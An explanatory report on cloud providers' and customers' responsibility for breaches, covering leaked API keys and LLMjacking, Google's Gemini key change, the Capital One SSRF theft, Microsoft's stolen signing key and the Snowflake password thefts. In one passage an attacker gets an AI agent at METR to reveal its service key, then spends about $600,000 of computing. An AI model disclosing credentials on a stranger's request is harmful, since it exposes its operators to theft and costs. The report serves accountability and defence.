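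GitHub now scans code for known key formats. Since early 2024, it has also blocked uploads to public repositories by default when it recognises a key, though the developer can override the block. GitGuardian thinks this is part of the reason the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable.

GitHub can block only keys whose format it recognizes. New AI companies' keys are more likely to get through, and GitGuardian cites 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, the Chinese company that left a database open in January 2025. A company that issues keys can help by giving them all a distinctive prefix, as Amazon does with AKIA. Meli and colleagues point out that a prefix makes a key no easier to guess, though it helps thieves search for leaked ones. Ordinary passwords, like those thieves used against customers of the data-storage company Snowflake in 2024, have no format to look for. The default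 block also would not have caught Uber's key in 2016, because the repository was private. GitGuardian finds that companies' internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets.

When Amazon learns that a customer's key is public, it notifies the customer and may attach a quarantine policy, which blocks certain risky actions such as starting new machines. It leaves the customer to cancel the key, since cancelling it could shut down a working business. Until the customer does, a thief can still use the key for actions the policy doesn't block.

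In January 2025 the security company Halcyon described a new use of stolen AWS keys by extortionists it called Codefinger. S3 lets customers encrypt files with their own encryption key, which they send with each request. Codefinger used this feature to encrypt victims' files again with a key that only it had, then demanded payment. Amazon does not keep a copy of these keys, so it could not unlock the files. S3 had worked as designed, and Amazon cited the shared responsibility model in its response.

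In November 2025 Amazon nevertheless announced that, from April 2026, new buckets would refuse this form of encryption unless the owner turned it on. The same would apply to existing buckets in accounts with no files encrypted this way. This went further than Amazon's 2023 change to public access, probably because customers who had never used this encryption lost nothing when it was turned off.

### Who pays when a thief buys computing

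Thieves could already use stolen keys to mine cryptocurrency at someone else's expense. AI models gave them something more valuable to take. The security company Sysdig calls the theft of AI model access "LLMjacking", after large language models, and dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some thieves resell the access. Stolen keys were also powering an automated hacking tool on sale in criminal forums, according to Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

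METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported the theft of an access key. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a rented AWS machine, behind a login page. An AI tool had written the application, and a flaw in it silently switched the login off. An attacker found the site and asked an agent to reveal its key to the AI company's service. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of AI computing.

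METR did not notice because it often runs very large tests and was not being billed, since the AI company had given it free credits. METR says there was no way to put a spending limit on such a key. Only the AI company could have provided one. The AI company therefore bore the cost of METR's mistake. METR publicly blamed its own practices, then tightened its rules for staff and added spending alerts where it could.

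When someone misuses an ordinary customer's key, the customer gets the bill. In the Google forum thread *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, one person reported $6,909 in charges on a key they had created during a live Google training session and said they had never shared. Google's support staff replied that usage not caused by a direct error on Google's side generally counts as "valid usage". The rule makes sense for the provider, which cannot easily tell theft from an expensive experiment that the customer regrets.

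The provider can usually see a sudden spike in usage long before the customer does. Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, set a Google Cloud budget of about $7 and woke up to a bill of about $18,400. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* traced the bill to a forgotten key in a published project and reported that the charges had also exceeded a $1,400 spending cap. *Surprise AI bills leave AWS and Google Cloud users aghast* (Vigliarolo, 2026) described similar bills at AWS.

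US law caps a cardholder's liability for fraudulent credit card charges at $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud early. A cloud provider that can charge the customer for stolen computing has less reason to build a limit that stops the spending.

### Google changes what an old key can do

In all these cases the customer or someone working for the customer had exposed something meant to be secret. In early 2026 it emerged that thousands of Google's customers had exposed keys that Google had told them to publish.

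A shop that shows a Google map on its website puts an API key in the page so that Google can charge the shop for the map. Any visitor can read the key in the page's source. Google told developers to paste it there in its instructions for Maps, and said in the security checklist for Firebase, its service for building apps, that such keys were not secrets.

Google then used the same kind of key for Gemini, its AI service. If a colleague at the shop turned on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project, every unrestricted key in the project also worked for Gemini, including the one on the map page. Google did not warn the owner. A stranger could copy the key from the web page, run Gemini at the shop's expense, and possibly read files the shop had uploaded to it.

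Leon described the problem in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, published by Truffle Security, which makes tools for finding leaked keys. Truffle searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working Google keys that could also access Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. This count of exposed keys in one archive gives little indication of how many thieves had used.

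Truffle reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. Truffle then sent examples from Google's own websites, including a key that had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from "Customer Issue" to "Bug". Microsoft had likewise told UpGuard that the Power Apps behaviour was intended before changing its position. In both cases, the behaviour had also misled the company's own staff.

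Google did have a defence, since developers could restrict each key to particular services, the console warned them about unauthorised use, and a key restricted to Maps would never have opened Gemini. But new keys had no restrictions by default, and the advice to publish them gave developers little reason to add any. Leon argues that this is a flaw in Google's product rather than a misconfiguration, because the key was harmless when the customer published it. That seems right, because the customer's share of the security work grew without the customer doing anything, and the shared responsibility model has no rule for a provider that changes what an old setting means. Press coverage largely agreed. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, wrote that "Google changed the rules without telling anyone."

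Google changed the product within months. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Google began blocking dormant keys on 7 May 2026, and from 19 June Gemini rejected any key without restrictions. Google also planned for Gemini to stop accepting any key of the old type by September and to require a new type that works only with Gemini unless the owner decides otherwise. The changes applied to existing keys too, which protected customers who had never heard of the problem.

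Google was slower to deal with the bills. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer named Danan, who had published a Maps key on Google's advice and was charged $10,138 within minutes, almost all of it for AI video and images. Google said it had found no evidence of fraud and at first refused a refund.

The larger sums are harder to connect to Google's change. Truffle Security lists a bill of about $82,000 as one consequence, but TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* does not explain how the thief got the key, so it may have been an ordinary theft. Google's representative responded to that complaint by citing the shared responsibility model. Truffle also mentions a $1 million bill, based on one developer's message in a chat group.

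Some customers got Google to accept the loss. In the forum thread *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, about a Maps key from 2018, a customer reported that on 24 August 2026 Google had approved a $19,522.33 adjustment. By 10 September, nearly three months after the charges, Google had still not processed it.

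## Capital One and Amazon, 2019

Amazon had long let programs on the machines it rents out get temporary credentials from an internal service, which is safer than pasting access keys into code. In 2019 a thief got credentials from that service and used them to copy personal data on about 98 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from the storage of Capital One, a large American bank.

Amazon and Capital One agreed publicly that the bank had misconfigured a firewall. Two senators and many affected consumers argued that Amazon was also at fault, because its internal service gave credentials to anyone who could get a request to it. No court decided whether Amazon was liable, but Amazon redesigned the service.

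### How the thief got the credentials

AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains how the internal service, called the instance metadata service, works. Software on a rented machine can reach it at a fixed numerical address that works only from that machine. The service supplies details of the machine, its network and its storage. If a customer attaches a role to the machine, which is a set of permissions for the programs running there, the service also supplies temporary credentials for that role. In early 2019, a program could get these credentials with the same kind of requests a browser sends to fetch a web page.

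The theft took four steps:

1. Capital One used a web application firewall, a program that checks visitors' requests and passes on the harmless ones. Because of a wrong setting, the firewall would also relay requests to internal addresses.
2. Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle, sent the firewall a request for the metadata service's address.
3. The firewall relayed the request. It now came from the bank's own machine, so the metadata service replied with the credentials, and the firewall passed the reply back to Thompson.
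4. The machine's role had permission to read the bank's storage. Thompson used the credentials to copy the files.

Security specialists call the second and third steps server-side request forgery (SSRF), because an outsider gets a server to send a request for them. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that Thompson had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016. Thompson probably needed no inside knowledge, though, since a researcher had publicly demonstrated the technique in 2014. A federal jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022.

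Most of the stolen records came from credit card applications. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the stolen data included names, birth dates, incomes, credit scores and payment histories, along with about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. Capital One says that in January 2021 it found about 4,700 more Social Security numbers in the stolen files. The government believed that it had recovered the data and that Thompson had not shared it or used it for fraud. The bank later made this its main defence in court.

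Any one of three changes would probably have stopped the theft. The bank could have set up the firewall correctly or given the machine a role that could not read applicants' files. Amazon could have made the metadata service refuse relayed requests.

### Amazon's reply to Senator Wyden

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in August 2019. Wyden accepted that people naturally look first at the company that lost the data, but his main argument was that if several organisations make similar errors, it is time to ask "whether the underlying technology needs to be made ..." (Finextra, *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach*, 2019). The Power Apps leaks raised the same issue two years later.

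Stephen Schmidt, the chief security officer of AWS, replied on 13 August that "SSRF was not the primary factor". He attributed the attack's success to a misconfigured firewall that the bank had installed itself, and said the bank had made things worse by setting permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He described SSRF as only one of several ways an intruder could have reached the data after getting through the firewall. He added that Amazon gave customers clear guidance about such attacks and sold its own firewall that could block them.

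Schmidt also said that Amazon knew of no other noteworthy SSRF attacks on its customers. Prosecutors alleged that Thompson had taken data from more than 30 other companies, which makes a single bank's mistake a less convincing explanation. Schmidt responded that Amazon had contacted those companies and that they had yet to report significant problems, according to Banking Dive. He conceded that there might have been a few SSRF cases that nobody had reported to Amazon.

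Schmidt's strongest point was about permissions. A firewall has little obvious need to read millions of credit card applications, and only the bank could decide what its machines were allowed to do. Schmidt argued that Amazon could not judge those permissions from outside, because only customers know what they intended. Even so, he promised that Amazon would scan the internet for customers' misconfigured firewalls, warn the owners, and do more to help customers narrow their permissions. Amazon was offering to do some of the checking while still insisting that customers were responsible.

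Schmidt's account of the order of events is less convincing. He described SSRF as something Thompson did after getting in, while the senators described it as how Thompson got in. Amazon's own explanation that November supports the senators. Amazon said that a badly configured firewall can give outsiders access to the network behind it, including the metadata service. Before Thompson had the credentials, the firewall's misconfiguration only let an outsider relay requests. As Amazon maintained, a skilled intruder might have found another use for that, but requesting credentials from the metadata service was easy.

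### The senators' case against Amazon

In October 2019 Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked the FTC to investigate Amazon. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC* argues that failing to protect the service against SSRF might be an unfair business practice. The senators wrote that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

The senators' evidence was that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that security experts had discussed Amazon's lack of it for five years. CIO Dive reported that in August 2018 an outside researcher had emailed Amazon about the weakness and recommended precautions like those of Google and Microsoft. The senators published the email. They argued that the FTC expects companies to act on such reports, and that Amazon had not acted or explained why not.

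An AWS spokesperson called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians" and repeated that the bank's firewall was to blame. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to say more, and it has not announced a case against Amazon over the breach. Capital One declined to comment. It seems never to have publicly blamed Amazon, and in 2022 Moore & Van Allen described it as still a strong advocate of cloud computing for banks.

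The comparison with Google and Microsoft is weaker than it looks for this theft. Their protection required a program to attach a fixed extra line, called a header, to each request for metadata, which stops an outsider who can choose only the address of a relayed request. Amazon later argued that many SSRF flaws also let attackers add headers, and explained that web application firewalls usually pass on all the headers they receive. If Capital One's firewall did so, Thompson could have added the header, and the same attack might have worked on Google's cloud.

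But that doesn't clear Amazon. It received a warning in August 2018 and released a defence stronger than its rivals' in November 2019, about four months after the bank announced the breach. The fifteen-month delay is hard to explain by technical difficulty alone.

### The $80 million penalty

On 6 August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, imposed an $80 million penalty on Capital One, payable to the US Treasury. The OCC (2020) found that the bank had not established effective ways of assessing risk before it moved significant technology operations to the public cloud, and had not corrected the deficiencies in time. The OCC considered these to be unsafe or unsound practices that broke its security guidelines. It counted the bank's efforts to notify and help consumers in its favour.

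The OCC penalised the bank for its planning and its slowness rather than for the firewall setting, much as the FTC had focused on SkyMed's general practices rather than on one open database. By the OCC's reasoning, the bank kept all its duties when it rented machines from Amazon and gained another, to find out beforehand what could go wrong. A bank that did this thoroughly in 2018 might well have discovered that Amazon's metadata service lacked a protection that competitors' services had. The OCC did not mention Amazon in its announcement.

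### What the court decided about Amazon

Consumers filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon. Some also named GitHub, where Thompson had posted details of the theft. A judicial panel sent the cases to the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, where the plaintiffs combined their claims in a single complaint against only Capital One and Amazon. They accused both companies of negligence and of profiting unfairly from the data. One complaint, *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, alleged that every defendant had known of the vulnerabilities and still failed to protect the data.

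Both companies asked Judge Anthony Trenga to dismiss the case. They argued that the consumers had not described any harm the law recognises, that the companies had not caused any, and that Virginia law imposes no general duty to safeguard personal information. On 18 September 2020 Trenga largely refused. According to Mealey's (2020), negligence, unjust enrichment and contract claims could proceed in part or in full.

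Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) reported that Amazon "can't avoid liability". This overstated the ruling, since Judge Trenga had only refused to end the case early.

The negligence claim mattered most for Amazon. The consumers had dealt with the bank and had no card agreement or privacy notice from Amazon to rely on, so they had to show that Amazon owed them a duty anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court’s Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020) reported that Amazon joined Capital One's request for Trenga to reconsider his view of that duty. The bank argued that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury. Trenga refused to reconsider, but later put the question to the Supreme Court of Virginia, which declined to answer it.

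The consumers' lawyers then reviewed more than 350,000 documents from the two companies and questioned 48 witnesses under oath. They also hired Stuart Madnick, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to explain the root causes of the breach and how the companies should have prevented it.

On 2 July 2021 Amazon asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. It argued that it owed the consumers no duty of care and was not liable for unjust enrichment or under the state laws they relied on. The consumers replied that Amazon had a duty to secure its networks and should have known about the threats to the bank's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021).

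Capital One had asked for summary judgment a month earlier, on a different ground. It argued that nobody could prove that Thompson had passed the data on before the arrest, or therefore that the breach had caused a particular fraud. This argument could have defeated the whole case without settling anything about firewalls or the metadata service.

Trenga heard both motions on 30 September 2021 but had not ruled on either when the consumers and the bank agreed on settlement terms that December. The *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2022) confirms that the motions were still pending, and that approving the settlement did not require the court to decide whether the claims were true. Courts did not return to what a cloud provider owes people who are not its customers until later cases, including the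 lawsuits over the 2024 thefts from Snowflake's customers.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Preliminary Approval Order* (2022), Trenga wrote that a reasonable factfinder could conclude that Capital One had breached its contractual obligations on data security. The bank had already agreed that its privacy notice contained such obligations. Trenga made no similar remark about Amazon, but that is weak evidence about Amazon's conduct, because he needed to show only that the court had the power to approve the settlement, and the contract claims against the bank were enough for that.

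### Who paid the $190 million

Capital One agreed to pay the whole settlement by putting $190 million into a fund. The agreement, attached to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2022), defines the parties as the consumers and Capital One. Amazon did not sign it, but the agreement releases Amazon from every claim connected with the breach and names it as an intended beneficiary of that release. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

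The agreement makes Capital One responsible for the entire sum, but Violation Tracker, a widely used database run by the research group Good Jobs First, lists a $95 million penalty against Amazon for the breach. According to its entry, the companies did not disclose how they would divide the payment, so the database wrongly assumes an even split. American Banker also reported that only the consumers and Capital One had signed the preliminary terms, and that the bank had already set aside the full amount.

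Amazon might have contributed under a private arrangement with the bank, but there is no public evidence that it did. It is also unclear why the consumers' lawyers released Amazon without a separate payment from it. The bank may have wanted to end the matter completely. If the consumers had won against Amazon, Amazon might have tried to recover the money from the bank, since AWS's standard terms make customers responsible for what happens in their accounts.

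The fund amounted to less than $2 for each of the 98 million Americans in the settlement. It did not cover the Canadians. People could claim up to $25,000 for documented losses, and at least $25 an hour for time spent dealing with the breach. Everyone could use services that help victims of identity theft. The lawyers asked for about $63 million of the fund in fees. Hundreds of thousands of people filed claims. One objector, Paul Higgitt, called the sum "absurdly low", but Trenga overruled him and approved the settlement on 13 September 2022.

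The agreement also required Capital One to improve its security for at least two years, but required nothing of Amazon. The bank promised to configure its web application firewalls better, tighten the rules on what machines could do and which storage they could read, and monitor its cloud systems more closely. It had already made or begun many of these changes.

### The second version of the metadata service

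Amazon had already changed its metadata service by then. In November 2019 it released a second version, in which a program must get a secret token before it can get credentials. The program asks for the token with a PUT request, a type that websites use much less often than the ordinary request for a page. The token works only from the machine that requested it, for six hours at most, and the program must attach it to each request for credentials.

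Amazon chose the PUT request because it had studied misconfigured firewalls and found that the vast majority would not relay one, so an outsider in Thompson's position would usually fail to get a token. Amazon added two more protections against outsiders who use other kinds of relay. The service does not issue a token if the request carries a header that relaying programs commonly add. Each packet also has a counter that drops by one at every device that forwards it, and by default Amazon sets the counter to reach zero before the reply containing the token can leave the machine.

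But Amazon left the first version on by default alongside the second. An outsider could still use the first version, so customers got the full protection of the second only if they turned the first off. Amazon recommended doing this for "added security", but it also described the first version as "fully secure" and promised to keep supporting it.

Amazon had a narrow basis for that description. The first version responded only to software on the customer's own machine, as its designers intended. But a firewall that relays strangers' requests also runs on that machine, and the service could not distinguish relayed requests from the customer's own. At the time, Amazon also faced dozens of lawsuits and the senators' letter, and its opponents would have quoted any admission that the old version was unsafe.

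AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) repeated that both versions were "fully secure" and set out the steps towards making the second the default:

| When | What Amazon did or planned | Whom it protected |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Released the second version, with the first still on | Customers who turned the first version off |
| February 2020 | Began checking that new products from its marketplace sellers and partners worked with the second version | Nobody directly, though it made switching easier |
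| March 2023 | Released a new edition of its Linux operating system that used the second version by default | Machines running that edition |
| November 2023 | Made the quick-start options in its console use only the second version | New machines that customers created this way |
| February 2024 (planned) | Let customers control the first version's default for a whole account | Accounts whose administrators used the setting |
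| Mid-2024 (planned) | Made the second version the only one on by default for newly released machine types | Customers who rented those types |

Amazon took about as long to address this as it did public storage buckets, and compatibility probably explains much of this delay too. The metadata service was more than ten years old by 2019, and turning off its first version without warning would have broken customers' programs that depended on it. Google added its protection in 2013, when its cloud was young and had far fewer existing programs that could break.

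Compatibility doesn't explain why Amazon left the first version on for new machines for so long, because a new machine has no old programs on it unless the customer puts them there. Amazon could have turned the first version off on new machines much earlier and let customers who needed it turn it back on. It eventually planned to do this for new machine types in 2024, when customers would be able to restore the first version even on a running machine. Under that plan, customers still had to turn off the first version themselves on machines they were already running.

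## Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, intruders linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, that used Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online. They used a signing key that belonged to Microsoft, so they did not need a stolen password or a wrong setting. Microsoft therefore could not blame a customer, as Amazon could blame Capital One's firewall for the 2019 theft.

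The most complete account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel of officials and private-sector security specialists. It interviewed Microsoft, several victims and Microsoft's main competitors.

### What a signing key does

When someone logs in to an email service, a login server checks the password and any second proof of identity, then gives the browser a token that identifies the user. The browser sends the token with each later request, so the user does not have to log in again. To stop people from forging tokens, the login server signs each one with a secret key. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by storm season* compares this to stamping a "seal of validity" on the token. The mail server checks only the signature and needs no list of the tokens in use.

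Anyone who copies the key can make a valid token for any user. Strong passwords and MFA do not help, because the thief never logs in.

Microsoft had separate keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for organisations' accounts. The stolen key was a consumer key from 2016, so it should never have opened a government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did:

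1. In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the information that servers need to check both kinds of signature in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account.
2. Its documentation told developers to check which kind of key had signed a token. The code library it gave them checked only that the signature was genuine.
3. In 2022 the developers of Microsoft's own email system started using the shared information. They assumed that the library made both checks.
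4. From then on, the system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key when someone asked for an organisation's email.

Microsoft's developers made much the same mistake as the Power Apps customers, who relied on a protection that was off by default. Microsoft has since changed the library so that it performs the second check automatically.

With the key and this flaw, the intruders could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, but they were selective, which Microsoft thinks was to avoid detection. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, shortly before the US Secretary of State visited Beijing. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and got into 503 personal accounts.

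### How the State Department noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule checked a log of opened mailbox items for programs that did not normally open them. It had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

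The State Department had this log only because it paid for a more expensive licence. Few of the other victims, if any, had bought that licence. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, said the two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity.

Detecting the intruders took expertise as well as a paid licence. The State Department's staff had three years' experience of tracking unusual access to mailboxes, and the board heard that few organisations analysed the log of mailbox access in detail. A small company with the same licence would probably have missed the intruders.

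Microsoft first assumed that the cause was on the customer's side, such as a stolen password or an infected device. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the thieves had taken tokens from those devices. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June that somebody was signing tokens with its own key. It revoked the key and fixed the flaw by early July.

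### Who could check Microsoft's account

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was also a victim, and the department asked for the logs. Microsoft switched on detailed logging, but this recorded only later activity. Microsoft had never collected the earlier records for customers without the expensive licence.

Microsoft had other logs internally and shared parts of them. It first told the department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed they had got in by 6 June. The department could not have found this error with its own records. The British victims also lacked the detailed logs, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

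Even the start of the break-in is uncertain, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the board heard that it may have begun earlier.

Who can show fault in a cloud breach depends largely on who holds the logs. When a storage bucket is left open, the setting is itself evidence, and outsiders can often see it. If a thief uses a forged token to open a customer's mailbox, the customer sees nothing wrong and must ask the provider whether anything happened, when it started and what the thief took. The customer cannot tell whether the answer is honest, though Microsoft seems mostly to have tried to answer honestly. Indiana depended on Microsoft in the same way in 2021, when it needed access logs to learn who had downloaded its contact-tracing records.

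The State Department found the first evidence against Microsoft because it had a licence that included detailed mail logs and had written its own detection rule. Without these, the evidence would have had to come from Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft does not know how the intruders got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that they had a quantum computer able to break its cryptography.

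In September 2023, Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and gave a probable explanation of how the key was stolen. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and the snapshot that engineers use to diagnose crashes had mistakenly included the key. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the intruders later found it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

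The intruders had indeed taken over an engineer's account in 2021. The engineer came from Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020, and the board faulted Microsoft for connecting the engineer's laptop to its network without discovering that it was compromised. But Microsoft never found a snapshot with the key in it. It realised this soon after publishing its explanation, and told the board in November 2023. When the board asked whether it would correct the public version, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It still calls a leak of this general kind its leading hypothesis.

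Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, and its reasoning is convincing. Customers who believe Microsoft has found and fixed the flaw will accept a risk they might refuse if they knew nobody had found it. Microsoft's customers had no other source of information about this.

### What the board called preventable

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. Microsoft had meant to retire the seven-year-old key in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the procedure contributed to a large outage. It had no alarm to alert staff that an old key was still in use. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, this one would not have worked in 2023. If the email system had checked the type of key, the thieves could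 have read personal accounts but not those of the State Department.

The board also compared Microsoft with its competitors:

| Provider | Practice the board described |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | One key signed tokens for all consumer accounts; replacement by hand, stopped in 2021; no check that Microsoft had issued a token |
| Google | Records the tokens it issues in a database where possible, so that a forged one fails; replaces keys automatically where possible |
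| AWS | Gives each user or role its own keys and signs each request separately, so that a copied signature authorises only the same action |
| Oracle | Requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which signs every request |

This comparison relies mainly on what the competitors told the board about themselves. Google also had a head start, because it redesigned its login system after a 2009 break-in by a group that investigators have linked to these intruders. AWS's system limits what one stolen key can open, but it gives customers their own secrets to guard, and many have published theirs in code.

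Still, the comparison weakens Microsoft's best available excuse, that an experienced, state-backed group will eventually get into anything. Each protection the board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers. The board accepted that any single failing might have been understandable, but thought that together they showed Microsoft had given security too low a priority.

### A board without penalties, and then no board

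The board could not fine anyone. Companies took part voluntarily, and its report contained 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud providers and the government. The board wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully, which a company facing a penalty might have been slower to do.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also had a weak legal footing. President Biden had created it by executive order, according to MeriTalk, and CISA managed and paid for it. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a draft law from CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), would have established the board in statute. But the board still depended on the executive branch when the Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025. That day, the acting secretary of DHS ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in a memo that cited "eliminating the misuse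 of resources", as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported.

The decision stopped the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked for the board to be restored in a letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025). One of them was Ron Wyden, who had pursued Amazon over the Capital One breach.

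By late 2026, AI had prompted new proposals in Congress. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill for a board that could summon witnesses to explain break-ins by AI agents, though it too would not assign legal fault. Johnson notes that AI companies largely control the investigation and reporting of such incidents, as Microsoft did in 2023. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

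### Who answered for the theft

Officials and the press held Microsoft responsible. CISA and the FBI wrote in July 2023 that every step to stop the activity was Microsoft's responsibility. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* was typical of the coverage in April 2024. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report.

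It is less clear whether this cost Microsoft any money. The board's report mentions no fine and no payment to a victim, but such matters were outside its remit, so a regulator or customer may still have recovered something. Customers would have struggled to put a price on their loss, because spies reading an ambassador's email does not create a specific sum to claim, as a fraudulent card charge does.

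Under the shared responsibility model, this failure was Microsoft's, because Microsoft runs the systems that issue and check tokens, but the model does not specify what a provider owes after such a failure. Contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the government about the victims without their consent. When the intruders had read employees' personal accounts, Microsoft could not at first give the employees' names to their agencies. CISA advised organisations to make sure their contracts covered logging and notice of suspicious activity, and the board suggested that federal contracts might require cloud providers to report attacks by foreign states.

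### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft replaced its other signing keys, began generating new ones on systems it considered safer, and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), Rob Joyce, a board member who led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency during the review, praised Microsoft's "significant effort".

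The board was more cautious, because in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had got into its corporate email. Microsoft later found that they had also reached some of its source code. The board took this as a sign that Microsoft had not yet given security the priority it needed.

Customers benefited most directly from Microsoft's changes to its logs. In July 2023 Microsoft promised in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers on the standard plan would get the email-access log and more than 30 other kinds of record at no extra cost. It also doubled the default retention period for their logs from 90 to 180 days. CISA's director said the agency had worked with Microsoft on this for over a year, so the talks began before the theft, though the embarrassment probably sped them up. The board later recommended that all cloud providers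 supply such logs free and keep them for at least six months.

Standard customers first got the email-access log in May 2024, and only as a preview. In a Microsoft post, *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit*, arishojaswi (2024) told administrators to run a command for each standard user's mailbox, or the new records might not reach the central log. An administrator who missed the post could easily have believed the log was working.

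Keeping records for 180 days would not have been enough to trace this theft. After Microsoft explained the theft in September 2023, customers wanted to check their records back to April 2021. Wes Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), pointed out that customers on the cheaper plan could look back only to June 2023, and most on the more expensive plan only to September 2022.

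## Snowflake, 2024

In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to copy data from the accounts of up to 165 organisations that used Snowflake, an American company that stores and analyses other companies' data. The victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster and the bank Santander. The thieves logged in the way a customer's staff would. Snowflake had not lost a key of its own, as Microsoft had the year before, and the dispute since has been over whether Snowflake should have let anyone in with a password alone.

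### How an old password opened an account

Companies use Snowflake to bring together records that would otherwise sit in separate systems. A shop might load its orders, its loyalty scheme and its staff files, so that analysts can search them all at once. One login can therefore open a great deal. The thefts went roughly like this:

1. Someone who worked for a customer, or for one of its contractors, picked up infostealer malware, a program that copies the passwords saved on a computer and sends them to criminals. The criminals often sell what they collect.
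2. The thieves looked through these collections for Snowflake logins. Each customer has its own login address, and infostealers usually record the address next to the password, so the thieves knew which account each password opened.
3. They typed in the password. If the account had no MFA, Snowflake let them in.
4. They listed the tables, copied the ones they wanted and downloaded them. Then they demanded money from the victim or offered the data for sale.

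Mandiant published its findings on the thefts in June 2024. By then, 165 organisations had received warnings that thieves might have reached their data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. Mandiant traced every case it had handled to a customer's stolen credentials. Infostealers had taken some of the credentials earlier, and the thieves had bought others (Pernet, 2024, *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*).

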